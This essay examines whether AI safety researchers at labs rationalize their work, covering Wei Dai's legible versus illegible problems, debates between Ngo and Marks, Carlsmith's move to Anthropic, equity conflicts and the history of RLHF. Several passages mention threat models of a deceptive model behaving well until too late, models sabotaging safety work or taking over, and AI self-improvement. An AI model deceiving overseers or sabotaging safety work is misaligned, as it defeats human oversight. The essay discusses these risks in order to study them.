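*Against the Bottom Line*, a LessWrong reply to *The Bottom Line*, points out that people always reach a conclusion by some process, whether physics, a parent's advice or a Ouija board. The quality of that process is what matters, so writing the conclusion first is not necessarily cheating, though *The Bottom Line* can make it sound that way. An experienced mechanic may hear a car pull up, decide that the brakes are going, and need ten minutes to explain why. Her judgment is a good reason to fix the brakes, even though she reached it before she could explain it.

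Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, described a similar experience. In November 2025 he learned that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had repeatedly said he wanted more philosophers to do this, yet the news made him feel bad and he couldn't say why. One day he woke up with the explanation, which he published as *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He thinks the same considerations had been guiding his choice of research problems all along, but that he first reasoned about them consciously that day.

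He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or easy to grasp, and illegible if it is obscure, hard for them to understand or in a common blind spot. He argues that they are unlikely to allow a model's release while a legible problem is visibly unsolved, but may well allow it while illegible problems remain. So when researchers solve a legible problem, they remove an obstacle to release and leave less time for the illegible ones.

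Suppose a lab won't launch a model that helps people build bioweapons. The same model gives subtly bad advice on moral questions, but the lab's executives haven't noticed. If the safety team fixes the bioweapons problem in six months rather than twelve, the launch comes six months sooner, and anyone working on the moral advice has six months less to fix it before launch. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing extinction, and that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it.

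Readers asked for examples of illegible problems, which Dai had left out because most people would not understand them or would deny that they were real. He later listed several in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), including the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research, and the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. The second is close to what Ngo accuses lab researchers of. Dai admitted feeling somewhat hopeless about ever getting the relevant people to understand all of these problems.

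Dai's feeling about Carlsmith fits the term "illegible research" better than these problems do, because he can explain the problems, even if executives don't follow him. If somebody had asked him the day before for his crux on philosophers joining labs, he could have said that he had a bad feeling and no reason, which would have sounded feeble. Or he could have made up a reason, in which case the demand for cruxes would have led a sincere person to rationalize.

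But an outsider would have trouble telling Dai's experience from the clever arguer's. He disliked a decision and later found an argument against it. Any difference lies in what produced the dislike, which nobody else can inspect. Other people can only examine the argument. One commenter doubted that legible problems stop anyone, since the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Dai's answer to this kind of objection was that the reasoning still works if "legible" is replaced with "likely to hold up a release". The same commenter worried that legibility might track importance fairly well, in which case the essay would draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems and into navel-gazing.

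Dai was struck that nobody seemed to have written down his argument in decades of discussion, though one commenter thought a 2023 talk by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris contained the core of it. Dai wrote that grasping such a point intuitively but failing to state it is almost as bad as missing it, because people working on legible problems can't respond to an intuition they have never heard.

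### Legible results as a check on hunches

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check themselves), was the researcher who told Ngo that he had a warped view of science. Marks thought Ngo undervalued legible progress and glamorized illegibility. He argued that practical applications are a good way to find out which insights are real, and that people overrate their ability to recognize progress by argument alone. He warned that Ngo's way of picking promising work would leave him prone to "intellectual fads". His example was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. Ngo often praises it, but Marks said that many of the people who do it think their field is full of shoddy work and illusory progress.

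Ngo replied that he mostly admired the early work and wouldn't defend the average paper. He said that asking only whether a method works yields very little information, and that he prefers the way Darwin stared at birds and beetles that others would have found mundane. He also thinks that agent foundations, a theoretical field that studies what agents are and how they reason, is making very important progress, but he found the intuitions behind this view hard to convey. So Ngo, who wants others to state their cruxes, relies partly on judgment that he can't fully state. This is consistent with his norm, because a crux is not a complete argument, but a strict version of the norm would hurt him too.

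Marks is right that hunches need some check, and Kulveit's argument supports him. If incentives shift beliefs that people never put into words, then a lab researcher's instincts are no safer than her arguments, and they give readers less to examine. If a community excused anyone who appealed to tacit judgment, rationalizers would soon appeal to it too.

Rewarding legible results also creates a bias. Raemon, a commenter drawing on Dai, told Marks that companies are already motivated to solve legible problems. He argued that solving one earlier doesn't give anybody more time afterwards, so what matters is how many years people spend on the problems that are harder to think about before the legible ones are solved. Another commenter objected that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to fix but not obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for the fix. If so, faster progress on it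 may still help. Even then, if Nora's managers and readers all reward legible results, they will push her toward work that also improves the next product, which her shares already give her an incentive to do.

Nora's colleague with the strong hunch could partly satisfy his critics by stating a crux, even without an argument for the hunch. He might write, "I can't explain why this should work, but I'll drop it if two researchers outside the lab haven't found a use for it by June 2029." Muehlhauser would accept the hunch as long as the colleague labelled it as one. Stating a crux is much easier than writing a theory of impact, but it could still make him give up too early if Ngo is right that the wider field often needs decades to recognize a breakthrough. It also wouldn't have helped Dai, who didn't know what was driving his choices and so couldn't have said what would change them.

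### What a reader learns when someone passes

How much these complaints matter depends on how often sincere researchers and rationalizing ones can each meet the norm. As an invented example, suppose 100 safety researchers are sincere and 100 are rationalizing. A reader who knows nothing else about one of them should put the chance that she is sincere at 50%.

If 90 of the sincere researchers and 80 of the rationalizers can state plausible cruxes, then 53% of the 170 who pass are sincere, and the reader has learned almost nothing. Now suppose a third of those 90 sincere researchers rely on tacit judgment and can't state cruxes. Then only 60 of the 140 who pass, or 43%, are sincere. A different test is whether people admit it when one of their cruxes fails. If 70% of sincere researchers and 20% of rationalizers do, as in the earlier example of silence about a dead crux, then 78% of those who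 pass are sincere.

| Test | Sincere people who pass | Rationalizers who pass | Sincere share of those who pass | Sincere share of those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating cruxes | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Stating cruxes, when a third of sincere people rely on tacit judgment | 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |
| Admitting that a crux failed | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |

With tacit workers in the group, a funder who backed only the people who passed the test of stating cruxes would end up with more rationalizers than if she had chosen at random, and two-thirds of the people she turned away would be sincere. This happens only because rationalizers are the more fluent group in the example. If only 40% of rationalizers could state a plausible crux, 60% of those who passed would be sincere, and the test would be somewhat useful even though it still failed many honest people.

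Admitting that a crux has failed separates the groups much better, but this test applies only to people who have stated one. Suppose that all 60 sincere researchers and 80 rationalizers who stated a crux see one fail. At the same rates, 42 sincere researchers and 16 rationalizers admit it, so 72% of those who admit it are sincere. The reader learns nothing from this test about the other 40 sincere researchers, who never stated a crux.

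The 20% may not last, either. If the community starts to admire people who admit that their cruxes failed, Kulveit's argument suggests that clever rationalizers will learn to write graceful admissions and then stay where they are. If 60% of them did this, an admission would raise the estimated chance that someone is sincere from 50% to only 54%.

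## How lab researchers and their defenders answer the charge

Most of the lab researchers who have answered their critics at length don't deny that money and colleagues can bias a person's judgment. They say that their work may well be doing good anyway, and that they disagree with the critics about facts.

### Marks's reply to Ngo

Sam Marks of Anthropic, who told Ngo that he had a warped view of science, also gave the fullest defense of working at a lab in the comments on *What just happened?* He described himself as probably a central example of the people Ngo would want to persuade to do something else. His team works on honesty in models, on auditing them for misalignment and on improving oversight. (He calls it the scalable oversight team, though its name in MATS's *Sam Marks*, a profile from a training program for safety researchers, is Cognitive Oversight.)

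Marks boiled the most persuasive part of Ngo's case down to a short argument. He follows a policy similar to that of Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, two of the researchers behind RLHF. Those people made things worse, so he should change his policy. He accepted the first step fully, because as he read about Christiano's choices he kept thinking that he would have made them too. He also agreed that he should abandon a policy that had turned out badly, and said he wouldn't argue that this time will be different. So for him "everything hinges" on whether their work did make things worse, and he isn't convinced that it did. (The next section examines that question.)

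Marks granted that alignment research made AI products more valuable, which attracted investment and sped up capabilities. But he thought almost any progress on alignment would do this, because many of the faults that customers notice are alignment faults. He wanted Ngo to count the benefits too. He said that current models mostly don't cause havoc, although they could cause a lot of it. They also write out their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor, and they are somewhat useful for tasks that nobody can score automatically. Marks could imagine a world in which none of this was true. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but he attributed most of them to luck.

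Marks is also hopeful about a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps people make the next one safe. Each model would have to avoid taking over, not sabotage the safety work, and be good enough at that work to be worth using. He argues that if the plan has any chance of working, even small improvements to the next model matter a lot. Ngo thinks this approach is fragile because nobody can measure how close a model is to taking over, so a company could keep believing in the plan until it failed.

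Ngo declined to do the accounting Marks asked for, because he thinks nobody can reliably evaluate the counterfactuals involved. Instead he compared the situation to the years before the First World War, when each country had sensible-sounding reasons to arm. Marks thought this comparison fit people who want their favorite company to win the race. He suggested that others are more like medics, or like engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that their army will fight better as a result. Ngo liked the comparison with weapons engineers and thought it described Marks well.

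To show that he wasn't mainly trying to put Anthropic ahead, Marks said he asks himself how he would feel if his research were public. If he would be glad for every AI developer to have it, he probably didn't do it to give Anthropic an advantage. He also volunteered that he publishes less of his work than he used to, which he called "maybe a bad sign". Some of the unpublished work is dull, and some would reveal details of how Anthropic trains its models. Some would also make models more commercially valuable, so to publish it he would have to fight colleagues who care more about winning the race.

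This is a decent test, partly because outsiders can count papers, but it detects only one motive. A researcher who took the job for the salary could be happy to publish everything, and Christiano did publish the RLHF research that Ngo considers harmful. Marks acknowledged that he and Christiano might still be rationalizing in other ways.

His career advice was less favorable to labs than one might expect. He said speeding up a preferred AI developer is very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world. He recommended METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other outside groups alongside the labs' own safety teams, and thought some lab safety researchers should perhaps move to them. He doubted that people should join a lab to gain political leverage there, because he expected employees to lose influence as AI takes over more of the research. In his experience, Anthropic's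 leaders respond to good arguments, but he added that if they have tricked him about this, they would probably trick a newcomer too. He also warned that lab staff may select favorable evidence or exaggerate how much good a job would do, and advised applicants to talk to thoughtful people who don't work at an AI developer.

Someone who only wanted to defend Anthropic probably wouldn't have written this. But none of these concessions requires Marks to do anything. He has a policy of neither denouncing nor cheering for groups in public, so that readers can take what he writes at face value. Ngo sees public criticism of the powerful as a sign of integrity, but Marks's policy would seldom let him give that sign, so readers can't infer much from his silence about Anthropic's faults.

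### Carlsmith's statement before joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose move to Anthropic troubled Wei Dai, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led a team that investigated the beliefs behind its spending on AI. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), about two weeks before he started. He was going to help write the document that sets out how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should think and behave, and he now does that work, according to *Joe Carlsmith*, a short profile by Forethought.

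He thought the job might be the best way for him to help, and he found this plausible enough to make the job worth trying. He believed his background suited it, and after years of writing about frontier AI from a distance, he wanted to see it up close. He also raised an objection to his own project, which was that most of the danger may come from models that disobey such a document, in which case its wording hardly matters. He answered that a model could also do terrible things while obeying a badly written one.

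Carlsmith devotes much of the statement to his doubts. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He doesn't think any developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else may build it anyway. He still believes that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. But his decision to work there doesn't depend on that belief, because he would be willing to work at a harmful company if his own work there did enough good.

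He wrote that he would have a strong reason to leave Anthropic if he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted. Under terms he negotiated in advance, Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He hopes that if he comes to see the job as a mistake he will admit it and quit, though he thinks he is more likely to leave because he has found something better to do.

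He also wrote that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race, but he didn't say under what conditions. Michael Dickens asked him for them in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Another commenter repeated the question and quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who was working at Anthropic. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky had said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would want to know whether a pause would prompt governments and rivals to act or just make them laugh.

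Carlsmith's statement is weak as a set of cruxes. It contains no date or event that would oblige him to leave, so he could stay for ten years without contradicting it. It is more useful as a baseline, because he recorded his estimate of the danger before he had any Anthropic shares or colleagues. Kulveit worries that beliefs drift without anyone noticing, and in 2028 readers can ask Carlsmith the same questions and compare his answers. Carlsmith refused to promise that his views wouldn't move toward those of his colleagues, since he might learn something from them. That is reasonable, but it means that readers couldn't tell from a change in his views what had caused it.

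The commenter Greg Colbourn thought the statement read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic. He accused Carlsmith of contorting himself to justify a job he knew deep down was wrong, and suggested that Carlsmith lobby for an international treaty instead. Someone else replied that Carlsmith just weighed the objections differently. Carlsmith's candor doesn't settle whether he was rationalizing, because both a sincere person and a rationalizer who wanted to satisfy a scrupulous audience would include plenty of doubts.

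One reader asked why Carlsmith hadn't signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. He answered that he had got stuck on the condition about public support and wanted to think it through, and ideally write about it, before deciding. A philosopher might well have that difficulty, but it is also a convenient reason for a new employee. Readers can check whether he later wrote about the condition or signed.

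### Refusing shares or pledging them

In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader named Adam asked why Carlsmith was willing to take equity. Adam thought researchers whose findings might show a model to be unsafe should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune by reporting them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it, though he might still worry about his salary. But he wasn't willing to turn down so much money casually. He wanted some of it for donations and some for security, his family, and the freedom to fund his own projects. He planned to accept the shares, keep thinking about it, and give them up later if he changed his mind.

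This answer is frank, but it postpones the decision about whether to keep the shares until Carlsmith has had a stake in the company for months or years. If shares do distort judgment, they could distort that decision too.

In the same discussion, another Anthropic employee defended holding equity. The employee could not recall ever thinking about the shares while arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. When a commenter objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, the employee agreed that outsiders should take the risk seriously, but still thought other pressures were far stronger, including a stable, high-status job, a fear of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know. The employee guessed that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco has at least ten times as much effect as equity on how a person sees these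 questions.

The employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half their shares to charity, but didn't claim that this removed the bias. Colleagues at Anthropic plan to support similar causes with far larger sums, so even an employee with no shares would have nearly as strong a charitable reason to want the company to succeed.

Pledging can even increase the amount of money that depends on the share price. Suppose Nora has $10 million in shares, pledges half, and her lab adds three shares for each one she pledges. She keeps $5 million for herself, and her charities can expect $20 million. If the share price falls by 20%, she loses $1 million instead of $2 million, but her charities lose $4 million. If she cares a quarter as much about her charities' money as about her own, she minds the fall as much as she would have without the pledge. If she cares more, the pledge gives her a stronger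 reason to want the price to stay up.

Refusing shares works better, though Nora would still know that her friends' donations depended on the share price. Carlsmith considered several policies, including paying everybody in cash and paying only safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay the same. He worried that if safety staff earned less, good researchers who care somewhat about safety but also about money would choose capabilities work instead. Equal pay in cash seems the best of these options for people who judge whether a model is safe, since they wouldn't have to choose between independence and income.

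One commenter saw an advantage in keeping the shares, because an employee who calls for a costly delay is more persuasive to colleagues if she will lose money along with them. The commenter doubted that this would persuade outsiders, many of whom assume that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

Somebody else suggested that if equity could sway a person's judgment, that person is wrong for the job. Adam replied that it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival is at stake in a particular decision, and that even honorable people are prone to rationalize when the evidence is ambiguous. Another participant thought that friends and colleagues might distort judgment more than equity does, but concluded that lab staff should both refuse the equity and have a plan for handling social pressure. That seems right, because a larger bias is no reason to keep a smaller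 one that is easier to remove.

### Disagreement without bias

A commenter on Ngo's essay accepted that alignment researchers had sped up AI, but thought that deep disagreements explained more of the dispute than motivated reasoning did. For example, some people expect AI systems to do most of the work of alignment, perhaps 90%. If they are right, faster progress brings forward the means of solving the problem as well as the danger. Others care less about raising the odds that humanity survives than about how good the future will be if it does, so they worry less about acceleration. The commenter also guessed that the community had brought advanced AI forward by at most four years, but still thought there was heavy motivated reasoning at Anthropic.

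Another defender of lab work argued that the people who build AI will determine how carefully it is built, so some of them should be people who fear it. If everyone with such fears had stayed away for the past 15 years, the commenter said, Google, Facebook and others would still have made progress, and no lab executives would have publicly expressed worry about extinction. The commenter admitted that people could use this argument as cover for seeking power, but thought it was correct anyway. Ngo replied that the community had for too long taken people's stated concern about extinction as evidence that it guides their decisions.

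Ngo advised people to choose as if they were choosing for many others as well as themselves, and thought this would make them less likely to join unethical organizations. A reader pointed out that the lab defender had used the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion, by imagining a world where every worried person stays away and judging it worse.

Bias could still have played a part, since it could influence which assumptions a person finds plausible. Lukas, who had defended reasoning about counterfactuals, told Ngo that he could show people were rationalizing in two ways. He could show that any clear-eyed weighing of pros and cons would have come out against their work, or that their arguments were so bad, or changed so much over time, that rationalization explained them better than an honest attempt to weigh the benefits. Ngo said he couldn't do the first. He relied on the second,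 and complained that people didn't change their views enough after ChatGPT came out. Lukas wasn't persuaded in Christiano's case.

A similar check would work on current staff. Suppose a safety researcher says faster AI progress is fine because AI systems will do the alignment research, and her lab then assigns nearly all its AI labor to new products. If her view really depends on AI systems doing that research, she should object loudly. If she doesn't object, honest disagreement becomes a less likely explanation of her views.

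### The critics' own incentives

Critics of the labs also have incentives to believe what they say. MIRI has paid Eliezer Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Nate Soares, who wrote a book with him about the danger from AI, about $235,000. If they said the danger was small, MIRI's donors might well stop giving. Ngo may be following incentives too, since his contrarian essays seem to have won him status.

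These salaries are large for a nonprofit, but the two men could probably earn similar sums elsewhere. Soares was a software engineer at Google and Microsoft, and a researcher on OpenAI's team for catastrophic risks starts at $310,000 to $460,000 plus shares. Yudkowsky has also changed MIRI's direction twice. He began by trying to build advanced AI as fast as possible, realized in 2001 that alignment might be a problem, and in the early 2020s said publicly that technical work on it wouldn't finish in time. He has said that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so he would feel free to change his mind again. A gift like that helps only with money, and Yudkowsky would presumably still find it painful to conclude that he had been wrong after warning about AI for over two decades.

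Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to speed up AI, doesn't think money explains Yudkowsky's views. He accepts that he stands to gain far more from his own views than Yudkowsky does from his, but points out that he was publicly disputing the case for AI risk from at least 2023, before he intended to start a company. Like the Anthropic employee, he believes that people's social circles influence them more than money does. If that is right, critics can't easily claim to be immune, since many of them live and work among people who agree with them.

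Pointing out the critics' incentives is a fair reply to anyone who treats them as neutral judges, but it doesn't otherwise help the labs, because a bias on one side doesn't correct a bias on the other. The financial stakes also differ. A MIRI researcher who changed her mind could lose a salary, while an early Anthropic employee could lose tens of millions of dollars.

### When a motive matters

In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for dismissing a claim by explaining why someone would want to believe it. His essay *Bulverism* names the habit after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver, who as a boy hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he says so only because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he need never refute anyone, since he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain the error. Lewis insisted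 that you have to show that someone is wrong before you explain what led them to the error.

He gave the example of someone who does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank. Studying his psychology won't reveal whether his conclusion is wishful thinking. You have to work through the sum yourself, and only if you find a mistake does it make sense to ask what caused it.

Lewis's argument is a good answer to critics who dismiss Marks's arguments because Anthropic pays him. Anyone can examine his claim that progress on alignment inevitably makes products more valuable, and whether it is true doesn't depend on who employs him. But Lewis assumed that people can check a claim for themselves, and outsiders can't check Marks's report that Anthropic's leaders respond to good arguments. They have to decide how far to trust him, so his incentives are relevant.

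Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is safe, and a researcher who has seen confidential tests calls it safe. An independent researcher would say this 90% of the time if the model were safe and 20% of the time if it weren't. Nora, who owns shares in the company, would say it 95% and 60% of the time. The independent researcher's reassurance raises the outsider's estimate to 82%, but Nora's raises it only to 61%. If either called the model unsafe, the outsider's estimate that it is unsafe would rise to 89%. These invented numbers show how a conflict of interest can weaken a person's reassurances without weakening her warnings. This assumes that the conflict pushes toward reassurance, which people who regard talk of extinction as marketing would dispute.

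Most researchers' statements mix argument with testimony. Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic includes reasoning that readers can judge for themselves, but also his impression that Anthropic's attitude to safety is better than that of some competitors. Readers can ask what that impression is based on. His shares matter more when more of the case depends on such impressions.

### The facts in dispute

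The two sides disagree on several questions of fact. In this table, the answers in the middle column make lab work look better and those in the right column make it look worse, though few people agree with the same column on every row.

| Question | Answer that favors lab work | Answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Did earlier alignment research at labs make things worse? | Its benefits for safety outweighed the speed-up | It mainly sped up AI |
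| What would have happened if worried researchers had stayed away? | Others would have built similar systems within a few years, with less care | Progress would have been much slower, leaving more time |
| Can AI systems do most of the work of making their successors safe? | Yes, if people improve each generation enough | No, because nobody can tell when the process is failing |
| Can governments or companies agree to stop? | Probably not, so the builders need to be careful | Yes, if more people push for it from outside |
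| Would a lab give up a lot of money for safety? | Yes, if staff bring good evidence | No, commercial pressure would win |
| How much do shares and colleagues distort judgment? | Little enough that thoughtful staff can correct for it | Enough that sincere staff can't tell |

Evidence on these questions wouldn't persuade everyone equally. Marks has said that he should change course if earlier alignment research made things worse. Ngo doesn't claim to know whether speeding up AI was bad for the world, so proof that it did little harm might not change his mind about the researchers. He mostly cares whether they were rationalizing, so the question in the last row matters more to him than the one in the first.

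## The arguments for RLHF and faster scaling as a test case

Both sides of the debate over whether earlier alignment research did harm, and whether the researchers were rationalizing, draw on events from 2017 to 2022. In those years, people who feared an AI catastrophe developed RLHF and helped OpenAI build much larger language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. They had a safety reason for nearly every step. The work led to ChatGPT, which Ngo considers one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI.

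### Why safety researchers wanted RLHF

To train a model with RLHF, developers ask people to choose between pairs of its answers. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the first model by trial and error until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. This is useful when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but it has a weakness, since a wrong answer that looks right will also get a high score.

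In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF. He first wrote about the idea in 2015, two years before joining OpenAI full-time. He never expected the simple version to be enough, because people would struggle to judge the consequences of complicated actions and a deceptive model might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He hoped to address these problems with more elaborate methods. In iterated amplification, people use AI assistants to break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, which his colleague Geoffrey Irving favored, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

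All these methods require a model to learn from slow, expensive human judgments. Most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that was impractical, and he wanted to show that it wasn't. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more persuasive. In 2017 the team used human comparisons to teach agents to play Atari games and to move simulated robots. Christiano then hoped to have a language-model prototype of amplification around the end of 2018, a schedule he now calls about 2.5 times too optimistic. Irving's team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

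Robin Hanson asks how to tell when an author reached his conclusion, and in this case the evidence is unusually good. Christiano was interested in training AI on human evaluations before he worked at OpenAI, so his salary there probably didn't produce that interest. The timing is weaker evidence about whether pay influenced the reasons he and others later gave for continuing.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

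Early language models were too weak to talk sensibly with the people judging them, so Amodei pushed OpenAI to build stronger ones. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model capable of "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Ngo quotes this remark from Hao's book *Empire of AI* in *What just happened?*. As Ngo understands it, Irving supported this strategy inside the company and Christiano opposed it. Amodei then led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 of the best chips available.

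According to Hao, Amodei planned to scale as fast as possible without releasing the result immediately, so that OpenAI could use its lead to make the model safe before less careful companies caught up. But in June 2020 OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3. Amodei had wrongly predicted what his employer would do, and he responded to this and other disputes by leaving to found Anthropic. He kept the strategy of building the strongest models first, with Anthropic carrying it out instead of OpenAI.

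OpenAI staff applied RLHF to larger models, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They still justified the work on safety grounds as a first step toward better oversight. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done much the same engineering. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on overseeing models, and says neither went very far.

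In 2021 John Schulman, one of OpenAI's original researchers, was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. That argument was enough to attract several researchers motivated by alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. A colleague on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling the people involved, before anyone knew how the project would turn out, that this was obviously not a good theory of impact.

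WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A researcher on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to a Reuters report shared in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. UBS analysts called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

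Ngo was at OpenAI when ChatGPT launched, but he doesn't clearly recall whether anyone defended the launch on safety grounds. He expects that the team thought someone else would do it if they didn't. Critics are therefore partly guessing at the argument they want to refute for the step that mattered most. Commenters on his essay couldn't settle whether the team included people who cared a lot about alignment.

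### Parallel work at DeepMind and Anthropic

Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind, whose leaders then thought that an AI would need a body, at least a simulated one, to become generally intelligent. He argued that language was enough. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. People at DeepMind argued that good safety research required larger models, and that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. Sparrow became important for Gemini, Google's main AI model. DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, had doubted that RLHF would work, but later said that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

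Ngo finds the safety argument suspicious. He says someone who feared reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF, which uses it. Alignment researchers at all three companies first scaled up language models and then added RLHF, which he takes as significant evidence of insincerity. This seems too strong, because a person could reasonably fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error in a virtual world, yet worry much less about a short round of the same training on a model that has already learned from human text. Marks, for example, still thinks language models are a safer kind of AI than the likely alternatives.

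Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, argued that alignment researchers used to have an excuse for not tackling the problem directly, because no general and highly capable AI existed to study, but that language models had removed that excuse. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing an assistant, the predecessor of Claude, so that it would have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer.

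Anthropic's next steps fit both readings. It had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. A commenter on *What just happened?* thought Anthropic might otherwise have had the chatbot that the general public uses. Ngo gives the company credit for holding back, which is hard to explain if safety was only a cover for trying to win. But it released Claude after ChatGPT came out. By April 2023, a leaked pitch to investors described plans to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times more capable than the best then available.

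Harsher critics conclude that Anthropic's founders had been speeding up AI since they worked at OpenAI, and that a product like ChatGPT would otherwise have taken years longer. Hao also thinks that only OpenAI could have done what it did. Ngo disagrees, because computing power keeps getting cheaper and somebody would eventually have trained such models.

But he has a better objection to the idea that someone else would have done it. In 2022 the main candidates for "someone else" were Irving's group at DeepMind and Amodei's at Anthropic, and both also consisted largely of people who cared about alignment. Even if each group was right that the others would go ahead without it, they could have talked to each other and agreed not to do it.

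### The overhang argument

Some researchers also argued that speeding up AI could make it safer. Spending early would use up the overhang, the room for a sudden jump later, so progress would be slower in the period that matters most, when models are close to being dangerous.

For example, suppose a model's power is the amount spent on it multiplied by the quality of the chips. Chip quality starts at 1 and doubles every two years. Models become useful at a power of 8 and dangerous at 128, and no company can spend more than 8. A company that spends the maximum from the start has a useful model at once, and its models become dangerous eight years later, when chips are 16 times better. A company that spends only 1 needs six years to get a useful model. If it then raises its spending to 8, its models become dangerous two years later.

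| Case | Useful | Dangerous | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early spending, chips improve at the usual rate | Year 0 | Year 8 | 8 years |
| Late spending, chips improve at the usual rate | Year 6 | Year 8 | 2 years |
| Early spending starts a boom, and chips improve twice as fast | Year 0 | Year 4 | 4 years |

In the first two cases, models become dangerous in the same year whether spending comes early or late, and early spending gives people six more years to study useful models. In the third case, progress from useful to dangerous models is still slower with early spending than with late spending, but models become dangerous four years sooner.

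Christiano estimated the size of this trade-off later in 2023, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, through better software for turning language models into agents, would slow it by half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day with very powerful systems is worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers can study real failures and governments are more attentive. On those numbers, the loss and the gain are equal. If years in the useful period count double in the third case above, the boom yields the equivalent of 8 ordinary years before danger, compared with 10 for late spending. Those years would have to count triple for the two to tie, at 12.

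Ngo mainly objects to how people used the argument. He says they picked whichever input to AI progress they wanted to speed up and assumed, often without saying so, that some other input would remain the bottleneck. One person speeds up algorithms because chips are scarce, another brings in foreign researchers, and a third wants to start a European AI project. If safety people find reasons to accelerate every input, no bottleneck is left to slow progress later.

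Chips were the best remaining candidate, and Ngo thinks events have undermined that too. AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and much of it pays for more computing power. He adds that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips. In that case, work that people justified as a way to use up spare hardware would have brought the danger closer.

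A commenter replied that Ngo had misread the argument. The commenter said everyone agreed that working on capabilities now would bring dangerous AI sooner, and the claim was only that the final stretch would take longer. That would still be true if software were improving itself, because it would have fewer chips to run on. But the commenter conceded that impressive demonstrations could undermine the argument by attracting more investment in hardware, as in the third case. Another commenter expected self-improving AI to arrive when chip investment was growing fastest, which would make the attempt to use up the overhang about as badly timed as possible. A third, who used to find the argument extremely convincing, thought recent events were reasonable evidence against it.

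The reply is right about the logic, but it doesn't justify everyone who used the argument. A slower final stretch has to be worth the lost years, and using the argument requires estimating both, as Christiano did. He also pointed out in a footnote that the effect must average zero across all inputs, since speeding up everything by a day brings the end a day closer. He thought investment in software was on the favorable side and improvements in computing hardware were well on the unfavorable side. That rules out the trick Ngo describes, at least for anyone who read the footnote. Christiano has also said that faster progress probably went from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, which would make the ChatGPT boom harmful by his own estimate.

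### Christiano's retrospective and Habryka's criticism

Christiano still defends his RLHF work. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that researchers can't do much about advanced alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions. He says nobody can convincingly claim that RLHF won't fix a problem until someone has built it, and that building it shows which fears are real. He also thinks that a community that avoided anything useful would lack the engineering skill to implement its own ideas.

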